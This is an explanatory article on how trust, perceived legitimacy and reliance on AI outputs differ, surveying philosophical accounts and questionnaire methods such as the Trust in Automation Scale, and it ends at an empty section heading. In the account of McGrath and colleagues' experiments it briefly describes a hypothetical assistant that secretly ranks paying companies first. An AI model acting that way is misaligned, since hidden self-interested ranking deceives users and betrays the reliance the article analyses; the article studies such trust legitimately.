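# Trust, perceived legitimacy and reliance on AI-generated outputs: how they differ and how user studies measure them

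## What trust, perceived legitimacy and reliance mean

In research on how people use AI, trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Perceived legitimacy is a person's judgement that an output or a decision, or the use of AI to produce it, is proper or appropriate by shared norms. Reliance is the behaviour of using or acting on an output, whatever the person thinks of it.

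Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, and the answer is yes. If she doubts the answer but takes both because she is in pain and the pharmacy is shut, she relies on it without trusting it. If she believes the answer but skips the second medicine because a mistake would be worse than a bad night, she trusts it without relying on it. She may also think the answer is accurate but that a chatbot is the wrong place to settle a medical question, since a pharmacist can look at her records and is accountable for errors. In that case she trusts the answer but does not regard it as legitimate.

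Questions like hers are common. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese reported a survey of more than 5,500 US adults that the polling firm Gallup and the health-care group West Health ran in late 2025. A quarter of the adults had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 46% had asked about the side effects of medicines. Of these recent users, 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither, so about a third had taken health questions to a source they distrusted. Fourteen percent of the recent users said the information had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider, but these could all have been people who trusted it. The survey therefore shows that people ask AI for health advice even when they distrust it, but not how often they act on advice they distrust.

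Some of this is due to need. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, 19% of people who had used AI for health questions said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for doing so, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The definition of trust above follows *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controls. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Lee and See place this attitude in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The woman believes that the chatbot has answered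 well before, feels that she can count on it, intends to follow its advice, and then takes the tablets. Trust is the second step and reliance is the last. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, apart from trust.

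An older, widely used definition comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Lee and See classed this willingness as an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour than an attitude. A researcher who accepts the 1995 definition can therefore count agreement with a questionnaire statement such as "I would follow this chatbot's advice" as trust. On Lee and See's account, agreement may also reflect other things, such as having nobody else to ask.

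Both accounts distinguish trust from the act of relying on someone. According to Mayer and colleagues, being willing to depend on someone carries no risk until a person actually does so. They proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and act when the trust is greater. This would explain why the same woman might follow a chatbot's advice about cough drops but ignore its advice about heart medication, with no change in her trust. Mayer and colleagues therefore held that researchers should measure risk-taking as actual behaviour, and should count monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk. If the woman rings a pharmacist to check before taking the tablets, she has relied on the chatbot less than someone who took them straight away, even though both took the tablets.

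Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that the truster sees as acting with a will of their own. Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can be such a party or is only something to rely on. Mayer and colleagues also argued that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?"

Trustworthiness belongs to the system rather than the user. It covers the properties that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts the system. For people, Mayer and colleagues named ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). For AI systems, *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) gives reliability, robustness and transparency as examples.

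Trust is calibrated when its level matches how well the system performs. Lee and See added that trust should rise and fall noticeably with performance, which they called resolution, and should attach to particular functions, which they called specificity. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally on recipes and drug interactions, without having considered that it might be better at one than the other, has trust of low specificity. That trust may be well calibrated on average but badly wrong for drug interactions. Distrust is the expectation that a system will mislead or harm. Many questionnaires measure it separately from low trust, although Lee and See used "distrust" for any trust that falls short of what the system can do.

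### Perceived legitimacy

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman gave the standard definition of legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by socially constructed norms, values, beliefs and definitions. He distinguished pragmatic, moral and cognitive forms. Suchman had organisations in mind, but Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) point out in *Organizational Legitimacy* that people can also judge the legitimacy of a practice. Using a chatbot to answer medical questions is one such practice.

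Suchman, who co-wrote that later chapter, had by then recommended dropping "desirable" from the definition because it invites confusion with status and reputation. Dropping it also helps with AI, because a free answer at two in the morning is desirable to almost anyone who needs one, including people who think a chatbot should not give it. Deephouse and colleagues also cite a narrower definition by the organisational scholar Leigh Tost, who defines legitimacy as the extent to which an individual perceives an entity as appropriate for its social context. User studies can measure these individual perceptions.

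Trust is an expectation about an outcome, while a judgement of legitimacy compares something with a norm. Better accuracy should therefore raise trust, other things being equal, but it may not change the mind of someone who objects that no doctor took responsibility for the answer. West Health's (2026) announcement of the late-2025 survey reports that most recent users of AI for health still preferred a human provider for sensitive conversations. This may reflect a similar attitude, but it is weak evidence, since people can prefer a doctor without thinking a chatbot improper. Because Suchman's definition of legitimacy includes the word "assumption", it also covers people who take a source for granted. Many people who type health questions into a chatbot every week probably do this, having never considered whether it is a proper source.

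### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

Benk and colleagues give the example of a physician who relies on a diagnostic system by accepting its prediction. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who has had a bad experience with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and now distrusts it. The judge may still base a sentence on the program's estimate, for lack of an alternative or to shift some of the responsibility.

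Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right output from wrong and acting accordingly. The older literature on automation called the two failures misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, refused to use automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Under-reliance also occurs with chatbots. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment with models from late 2024 in which participants sometimes ignored the chatbot's correct diagnosis.

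A patient can over-rely on an AI's warning by leaving out a medicine that is safe to take. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 (September 2025 version) the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only serious interactions. Of its 726 warnings, 349 concerned combinations for which UpToDate, a reference tool that hospitals use, listed no interaction at all. If UpToDate is right, a patient who left out a medicine because of one of these warnings would be over-relying on ChatGPT-5. Intensive-care patients take more medicines, and more unusual ones, than most people, so the proportion may not carry over to ordinary questions. Ceylan and colleagues also treated UpToDate as a comparison and not as the truth. Identifying over-reliance in any study requires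 an independent way of knowing the right answer.

These definitions classify each case by its result, which makes them somewhat crude. If a chatbot is right 99 times in 100 and the user cannot tell which answer is wrong, accepting every answer is sensible, yet accepting the wrong one still counts as over-reliance. Agreement can also be a coincidence. Eckhardt and colleagues note that when a user would have given the same answer unaided, it is unclear whether the AI played any part. Some researchers therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice, and two later measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, count only cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed.

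### What goes wrong when studies mix them up

In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argued that research on explainable AI, meaning systems that show users something of how they reach their outputs, had confused trust, an attitude, with reliance, a behaviour. They compared two experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and explanations increased how often they followed the machine's prediction, which the experimenters called "trust". In the other, people tried to understand an algorithm for university admissions, and explanations made no difference to their trust as measured by a questionnaire. The hotel-review experiment measured reliance rather than trust, so the two results do not contradict each other.

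Researchers who use only questionnaires to measure trust, or only behaviour to measure reliance, may wrongly infer one from the other. Scharowski and colleagues cite an earlier study of automated decision aids in which participants rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Even when higher trust changes behaviour, it may not improve decisions. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and users accept half of its answers without being able to tell which are correct. On average, they accept 35 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. If a friendlier tone then raises their trust and they accept 80% of the answers, they accept 56 correct ones and 24 wrong ones. They now under-rely less and over-rely more, but are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Whether they are better off depends on what they would have done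 without the chatbot and how much harm a wrong answer does.

People can use AI more even as their trust in its output falls. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports this pattern in a survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 43% to 33%. Use is also a loose measure of reliance, because a programmer who generates code all day may check every line before accepting it.

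### Rating scales and correlations

Most studies measure trust and perceived legitimacy with rating scales. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "This chatbot gives dependable answers", often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A questionnaire usually has several statements about the same attitude. The researcher reverses the ratings for statements worded the opposite way, such as "This chatbot is misleading", then adds up or averages all the ratings to get one score per person. The scores rank people, but a score of 6 does not mean twice as much trust as a score of 3.

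A survey question's wording and answer options affect how many people report trust. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* gives five options, from "strongly trust" to "strongly distrust". A third of recent users chose the neutral middle option, which helps explain why only 33% expressed trust. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Someone who would choose the middle option on Gallup's scale could well answer "a fair amount" on KFF's. The polls also differed in timing and in whom they counted as users, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Because of these differences, the two figures don't show that trust doubled within a few months.

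To find out whether people who trust more also rely more, researchers usually report a correlation coefficient, *r*. They measure how far each person's trust and reliance scores are from the group average for that score, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. On a plot of the two scores, 1 means that the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship, and a negative value means that one score tends to fall as the other rises.

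If trust and reliance were unrelated, about 50 of every 100 people with above-average trust would also be above average in reliance. With an *r* of 0.1, the number is about 53, barely above chance. With 0.4 it is about 63, a clear tendency with many exceptions, and with 0.7 it is about 75. These figures assume that both scores follow a bell curve. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one score that a linear relationship with the other accounts for, which is 1%, 16% and 49% for these three values.

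A correlation between trust and reliance does not show which one influences the other. Trust may lead people to rely on a chatbot, but Mayer and colleagues also expected people to think better of someone when relying on them turned out well, which would produce a positive *r* too. The value of *r* also does not depend on how high the scores are, so it could be close to 1 in a group of people who all trust a chatbot far more than its accuracy warrants.

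## Whether an AI can be trusted or only relied on

Philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance usually start with how people react when someone fails them. A person who merely relied on someone has reason to be disappointed, while a person who trusted them may have reason to feel betrayed. Since it makes little sense to feel betrayed by a light bulb, many philosophers conclude that people can rely on machines but not trust them. Others reply that there is more than one kind of trust, and that a climber can trust a rope.

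### Goodwill and commitment

The modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which described trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers who must keep buying there may rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, without trusting anyone who might be a poisoner. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, and trust the shopkeeper not to want them harmed. Another example is the neighbours of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

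Later philosophers turned this into a test, under which trust exists only where betrayal is possible. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier's own claim was weaker. She wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A customer whose bank gives out the wrong opening hours may well feel let down, but "betrayed" would be a strong word.

Defining trust by goodwill has also proved too narrow. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting goodwill. Katherine Hawley (2014) therefore replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells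 her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who counts on eating the leftovers is only relying on the colleague. If the colleague had promised to share, counting on the leftovers would be trust, and the person would have grounds for complaint if there were none.

Hawley also argued for a neutral state between trust and distrust. Most people neither trust nor distrust their doctor to repair their car, because the doctor has never committed to doing it.

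A chatbot's answer may contain the sentence "I will always tell you when I am unsure". On Hawley's account, this invites trust only if it expresses a commitment. It is hard to say whose commitment that would be, because nobody at the company wrote the sentence and the program can't be held to it.

### The argument against trusting AI

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that AI systems themselves, as well as the people behind them, should be trustworthy. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that this was a mistake. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. The argument that this still falls short of trust has three premises:

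- Trusting someone, as opposed to predicting what they will do, means expecting them to act out of goodwill or because they ought to.
- An AI system has no goodwill, because it feels nothing and is not moved by the fact that someone is counting on it.
- It has no obligations either, because it is not something that people can properly blame.

The premise about feelings is the hardest to refute, although Ryan's defence of it is dated. Ryan describes an AI system's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed, but developers train language models rather than writing out their replies. Ryan also limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and a chatbot that answers questions about drugs, law and cookery does not fit that description well. However, neither point shows that a chatbot feels anything.

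Some philosophers have tried to base trust in AI on something less demanding than feelings. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of both sides, describes one such argument by Starke and colleagues. Their example is a type of Berlin door key that can't be removed from the lock until the door is locked. They count the key as an agent in a minimal sense because it helps enforce a rule, and by the same reasoning an AI system can be an agent too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations that go with trust. Their doubt seems right, since people don't hold a key responsible when something goes wrong.

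Ryan's main concern about blame is that companies will escape it. Ryan argues that if a software fault causes a self-driving car to crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car made its own decisions. That is a good reason to keep people responsible, but it does not show that trust in AI is impossible. Durán and Pozzi distinguish the claim that people cannot trust AI from the claim that they should not, though the same authors often make both. Warning people not to trust chatbots would have little point if nobody could trust them.

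Ryan defends the remaining premise, about what trust is, with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will treat them well, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. The example is convincing about trust between people, but it is less clear whether it applies to software, which has no hidden contempt to restrain.

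The disagreement is partly about what the words mean. For Ryan, "reliance" includes the confident expectation that a system will perform well, which is close to what Lee and See call trust. The woman who believes the chatbot but skips the second medicine trusts it in Lee and See's sense, while Ryan would say that she has confidence in it but no trust. Economists often count some forms of reliance as trust. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) acknowledges the philosophical dispute and uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability and uncertainty.

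Reserving trust for agents also has a drawback. As Viehoff (2023) points out in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, it limits people's ability to distrust things that are not agents. If only agents can be trusted or distrusted, then the third of recent users who told Gallup that they distrusted AI health information were confused or talking about something else. It seems more likely that they did distrust it.

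### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen agrees that trust is more than reliance but argues that people can also trust things that are not agents. In one form of trust, a person relies on something and stops asking whether it will work. A novice climber halfway up a wall relies on the rope to stop a fall but does not trust it in this sense, because the novice keeps worrying about it. An experienced climber relies on the rope just as much and trusts it, giving it no thought.

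Nguyen noticed the same difference after a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control. Nguyen still relied on other drivers as much as before and thought them no less well-intentioned, but could no longer stop worrying about them. Accounts that base trust on goodwill do not easily explain this loss of trust.

Nguyen defines trust in an information source as an attitude of not questioning its information on a given subject. Someone who trusts a source tends to accept each answer at once and to resist reconsidering it later. Trust comes in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome it. A person can also trust a source while having general doubts about it. A memory researcher may know how unreliable human memory is and still act without hesitation on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Similarly, a person may say that chatbots often make things up and still accept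 every answer a chatbot gives. On Nguyen's account, that person trusts the chatbot, though their answer to a survey question about AI's general accuracy would suggest otherwise.

Nguyen argues that people do feel betrayed by objects, in particular those they have made part of their own thinking and acting. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but people react more sharply when their memory fails or their car's steering suddenly gives out. Critics can say that "betrayed" is only a metaphor here, and Nguyen concedes that comparing how phrases sound will not settle the question. The account does not depend on the answer, because the difference between checking and not checking is real whatever one calls it.

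A related proposal is that trust begins when a user stops monitoring a system. Durán and Pozzi describe a version by Ferrario and colleagues, in which a physician first checks a program's treatment recommendations and, after enough good results, follows them without checking. Durán and Pozzi object that people also rely on many things without monitoring them, so not checking may not be enough to separate trust from reliance. Nguyen's account partly answers this objection, because trust in Nguyen's sense includes some resistance to checking, while a person who merely hasn't checked for a while may still be ready to start at the first sign of trouble.

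### Trust in the people behind a system

Another way to keep the link with goodwill and responsibility is to say that people who trust an AI system are really trusting whoever built it. Ryan allows for this, saying that users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the company. Philip Nickel's version, which Durán and Pozzi also describe, gives the system a larger role. A physician can give a program some discretion, for example to estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, and expect it to work as it should. The developers are obliged to make sure that it does.

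This works best where developers can foresee what their product will do. Nguyen notes that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their systems work. People can also trust a product without trusting its maker, or the reverse. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares about what has happened to it since it left the factory, and hardly at all about the manufacturer's intentions. Likewise, someone may think well of an AI company and still doubt what its chatbot says about drug interactions, or dislike the company and accept everything the chatbot says.

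### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in AI as the belief that a system will keep to a particular contract, explicit or implicit. The contract might be to give correct answers or to protect the user's privacy, and trust in one does not imply trust in the other. They apply this definition to any automation to which users attribute intent, so they do not need to decide whether the automation has intent.

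One of their examples shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of trust. Suppose a credit-scoring program is right half the time. An explanation then reveals that it is right for 90% of applicants in one group and 10% in another group of the same size (the percentages are illustrative). The program's accuracy has not changed, but a loan officer can now trust it about the first group.

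Trust is warranted, on this account, when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This can happen when the user observes the system's reasoning and finds it sound, or when the user trusts it because of its record of performance. Trust can be calibrated without being caused this way. Two people might each correctly expect a chatbot to be right nine times in ten, one because she has checked a hundred of its answers and the other because he likes its confident prose. Both have calibrated trust, but only hers is warranted. If the company switched to a worse model that wrote just as well, the person who checks answers would notice, and the other would trust it as before. An experimenter can therefore test for warranted trust by changing how good a system is and measuring whether users' trust changes too.

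### Epistemic authority

Warranted trust in a source does not settle how much weight a person should give to what it says. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that it can be right to believe something because an authority believes it, if one conscientiously judges that this is more likely to lead to the truth than working it out oneself. On her account, the authority's view then replaces one's own reasons on the matter rather than adding to them.

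Setting one's own reasons aside and deferring to a more accurate source can produce more correct answers. Suppose a source answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a patient answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the source will be right on 36 of those. If the patient always defers, she gets 90 right. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 75. She can do better than 90 only if she can identify some of the six cases in which she is right and the source is wrong, as she might if she has information the source lacks, such as a known allergy.

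This calculation does not require the source to be a person. Zagzebski's condition concerns what an authority believes, and it is open to dispute whether a language model believes anything, but some philosophers have defended similar deference to AI without settling whether it has beliefs. Durán helped develop computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's outputs if it reliably produces scientifically valid ones, even when nobody can see how it does so. The evidence for reliability comes from technical testing, the scientific practice around the system and debate among experts. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that a system that is reliable overall can still tell a patient with cancer that they are healthy, and that it is unclear whether doctors may keep relying on it after that.

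To be justified in deferring to a general-purpose chatbot, the woman with two medicines needs to know how often it is right about drug interactions, and whether that is more often than she or her pharmacist would be. Few users know this. Many people may regard a chatbot as an authority, but a survey that counts them does not show that their deference is justified.

### What people report when they rate an AI's honesty

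Many trust questionnaires ask whether a system is honest or has the user's interests at heart. If Ryan is right, a language model cannot have anyone's interests at heart, and a respondent who agrees that it does is mistaken. The question may still be worth asking because, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust is separate from whether people treat it as if it could. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They also describe a model of trust that includes ratings of how ethical and sincere a system seems, which do not require the system to be a moral agent.

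People who find the same sentence natural may mean different things by it. Someone who rates a chatbot as honest may believe that it has good intentions, or only mean that it seldom makes things up. Others may be rating the company or the chatbot's friendly manner. *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* (McIntyre, Conover and Russo, 2025) links public trust in these systems to trust in the media, government and other institutions, so some answers may have little to do with the chatbot. Researchers could separate some of these meanings by asking respondents to explain their ratings, or by showing them identical chatbot answers under different company names.

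Low ratings are just as ambiguous. Someone may disagree that a chatbot "cares about my interests" because they suspect it of manipulating them, or because they think software cares about nothing, which is closer to Hawley's neutral state than to distrust. Suppose a person with the second view rates the chatbot 7 out of 7 for accuracy and reliability, and 1 for honesty and benevolence. Their average is 4, the same as if they had chosen the midpoint every time because they didn't know what to think. Researchers could distinguish these two cases by offering a "does not apply" option.

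## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Trust is an attitude that researchers cannot observe directly, so most of them ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. Such a questionnaire is called a scale, and each statement in it is an item. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) counted 30 scales and many single questions. The most widely used scale is the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), which dates from 2000, long before language model chatbots.

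### How researchers make and test a scale

Researchers usually start from a definition of trust and write more items than they need, drawing on older scales and interviews with users. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, began with 63 items from existing measures and nine from interviews and group discussions, and ended with 22. Experts also check whether each item fits the definition. They might cut "This chatbot is easy to use", because people can find a chatbot easy to use without trusting it.

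Several hundred people then rate the remaining items, and the researchers calculate how strongly each pair of items correlates. Suppose people who call a chatbot dependable nearly always also call it reliable, but are hardly more likely than others to call it warm. The first two ratings may then reflect one attitude and the third another. Factor analysis finds a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for all the correlations. An item's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. If two items depend on the same factor with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, they should correlate at about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they instead depend on different factors that correlate at 0.5, they should correlate at only about 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

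In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the correlations to decide how many factors there are. In a confirmatory one, they fix the factors beforehand and calculate how closely the expected correlations match the observed ones, preferably using answers from new people. Three common measures of this match are the RMSEA and the SRMR, which are 0 for a perfect match, and the CFI, which is 1 for a perfect match. Scharowski and colleagues used the conventional cut-offs of below 0.06 for the RMSEA, at most 0.08 for the SRMR and at least 0.95 for the CFI.

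Internal consistency is the extent to which people answer the items of a scale alike. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items that have similar spreads of answers and an average correlation of *r̄* with one another, it is

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

Longer scales have higher alphas even when their items are no more strongly correlated. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.54 have an alpha of 0.93, while three items with the same average have an alpha of 0.78. A high alpha also does not show that all the items measure one thing. Suppose the twelve items form two groups, one of seven and one of five, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and only 0.4 between groups. The average over all 66 pairs is still 0.54 and alpha is still 0.93, even though the items clearly form two groups.

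A trust scale is valid if it measures trust and not something else. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of related things, such as another trust scale. It has divergent validity if its scores correlate only weakly with measures of different things, such as a person's mood. It has criterion validity if its scores match some outcome or difference outside the scale. For example, people who have watched a chatbot make mistakes should score lower than people who have watched it do well.

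### The Trust in Automation Scale

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury built the TIAS from words that people link with trust in machines. They used cluster analysis to group the words, found one cluster for trust and one for distrust, and drew 12 statements from them. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

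In the original study, ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 to −0.96). Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. If so, a researcher can reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 ratings. Many researchers do this, while others report trust and distrust separately.

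To find out which is right for AI, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 US adults two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly, for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, or gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The car either travelled safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Each participant saw one system perform well and the other badly, and completed the TIAS after each video.

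The one-dimension model failed on all three measures of fit (RMSEA 0.157, SRMR 0.085, CFI 0.887). A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fit the answers better (RMSEA 0.103, SRMR 0.051, CFI 0.952), although its RMSEA still missed the cut-off. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

Scores also differed sharply between good and bad systems. The truthful chatbot averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, and the untruthful one 2.00 and 4.81. This is good evidence of criterion validity, but it does not show that trust and distrust are separate. Trust fell by 2.57 points and distrust rose by 2.50, about as expected if they were opposite ends of the same attitude. Apart from the factor analysis, the better evidence that they are separate is that people's positive feelings while they watched had a moderate correlation with trust but only a weak negative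 one with distrust. If distrust were just low trust, these two correlations should have been about equal in size.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the items could also explain the result. All the trust items are worded positively and all the distrust items negatively, and people may respond differently to negative statements whatever they are about. Researchers have found factors that reflect wording in questionnaires about how usable or attractive a website is. Adding an item such as "I am not confident in the system", which expresses a lack of trust without suspicion, could help test this. If it grouped with "The system is deceptive" rather than with "I am confident in the system", wording would be the more likely explanation.

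Even so, there is a practical reason to score trust and distrust separately. A newcomer to chatbots who has no grounds for trust or suspicion might answer 2 to every item. Someone who has found a chatbot excellent at poems but hopeless at finding scientific papers might answer 6 to every item. With the distrust items reversed, the newcomer's average is 3.7 and the other person's is 4.3. Both look lukewarm, although the newcomer has hardly any opinion and the other person has two strong ones. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately and never to combine them.

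They also warn against altering items. They cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the scale they use, and few then test the new version. Replacing "the system" with "the AI" is probably harmless, and Scharowski and colleagues did so themselves before testing the result. Moving a scale to a new subject is riskier. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) adapted 11 items from a scale about legal advice to AI assistants that answer health questions. In one adapted item, respondents say whether they would use "the hospital/clinic backing these technologies" if they had to pay for a professional. ChatGPT is not the product of a hospital or clinic, so ratings of this item are hard to interpret. The 11 items also mix beliefs about the assistants with intentions to rely on them.

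### From twelve items to three

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the TIAS with written descriptions instead of videos. In each of their first two experiments, 270 US adults read about one AI system and rated it. One system was a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan. In the first experiment, some participants read that the plan it ranked first last time had turned out to have poor reception, while others read that they had been happy with the plan. The second experiment varied the systems' honesty. In the dishonest version, the assistant had put companies that paid for placement at the top of its list without saying so.

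Participants gave the better version a higher trust score in all six comparisons, which also covered self-driving cars, a medical diagnosis app and a flight-booking app. The medical app, for example, averaged 4.66 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly. In the first experiment, people who were more trusting of machines in general gave higher scores to systems that had performed well (correlations between 0.41 and 0.67), but their general attitude made almost no difference to their scores for systems that had performed badly. In both experiments, how much people generally trust others was mostly unrelated to their TIAS scores.

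McGrath and colleagues also tested whether TIAS scores predicted people's intention to use the system. In the first experiment, the system's described performance, together with demographic details and general attitudes to trust, accounted for 35% to 64% of the variation in intentions, depending on the system. Adding the TIAS scores raised this to between 73% and 88%. These figures are very high, but participants rated their intentions in the same questionnaire, with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". They had only read about the system and never had to follow its advice.

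Like Scharowski and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found that two factors described the answers well. But McGrath and colleagues used a single score, partly because the whole scale had an alpha of 0.94. An alpha that high is weak support for a single score, because a scale with two distinct groups of items can easily reach it.

The item "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with the total of the other items, but "I am familiar with the system" correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39. This is unsurprising, since people can become very familiar with a system because it fails often. Kohn and colleagues describe a 19-item scale that has a separate subscale for familiarity.

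Twelve items are also too many for a researcher who wants to measure trust after every answer a chatbot gives. McGrath and colleagues therefore selected three of them for a short form. People rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it, and the score is the average of the three ratings.

In a third experiment, 182 people read about the phone-plan assistant and then completed either the short form or the full TIAS. On the short form, the assistant averaged 5.22 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly. On the full TIAS, the averages were 5.05 and 3.45. The bad assistant probably scored higher on the full scale because people who had received a poor recommendation did not necessarily think the assistant was deceptive or harmful. Their low ratings on the distrust items, once reversed, raised the average. A researcher who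 compares a short-form score from one study with a full-scale score from another could therefore mistake a difference between questionnaires for a difference in trust.

The short form distinguished good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the full scale did. It even worked in a fourth experiment, on honesty, although none of its items mentions honesty. It also predicted intentions slightly better than the full scale, but some of that advantage came from how McGrath and colleagues chose the three items, which they picked partly because they correlated with intentions. The main drawback of the short form is that it has no distrust items, so a low score could come from someone who suspects the assistant of cheating them or from someone who has never used one.

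Many researchers go further and use a single item of their own. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated the statement "The given response is trustworthy" from 1 to 5. A single item is quick to answer, which suits studies in which people judge many answers. However, researchers cannot calculate alpha from one item, and a careless click changes the whole score. They also cannot tell whether a participant took "trustworthy" to mean accurate, honest or written by a doctor. If each research team writes its own item, differences between their results may be due to the wording, as with the Gallup and KFF polls.

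### Scales for health advice

Studies of AI health advice differ in both the scales they use and what they ask about. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants read sets of health information and rated each on 13 items, such as "The information appears to be objective". The items were internally consistent (alpha = 0.92), but they measured trust in a particular text. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) asked about AI health advice in general, with separate items for appointment times, preventive care, diagnosis and treatment. Separate items can show whether people trust AI for appointment times but not for diagnosis, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

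### Scales for language models and generative AI

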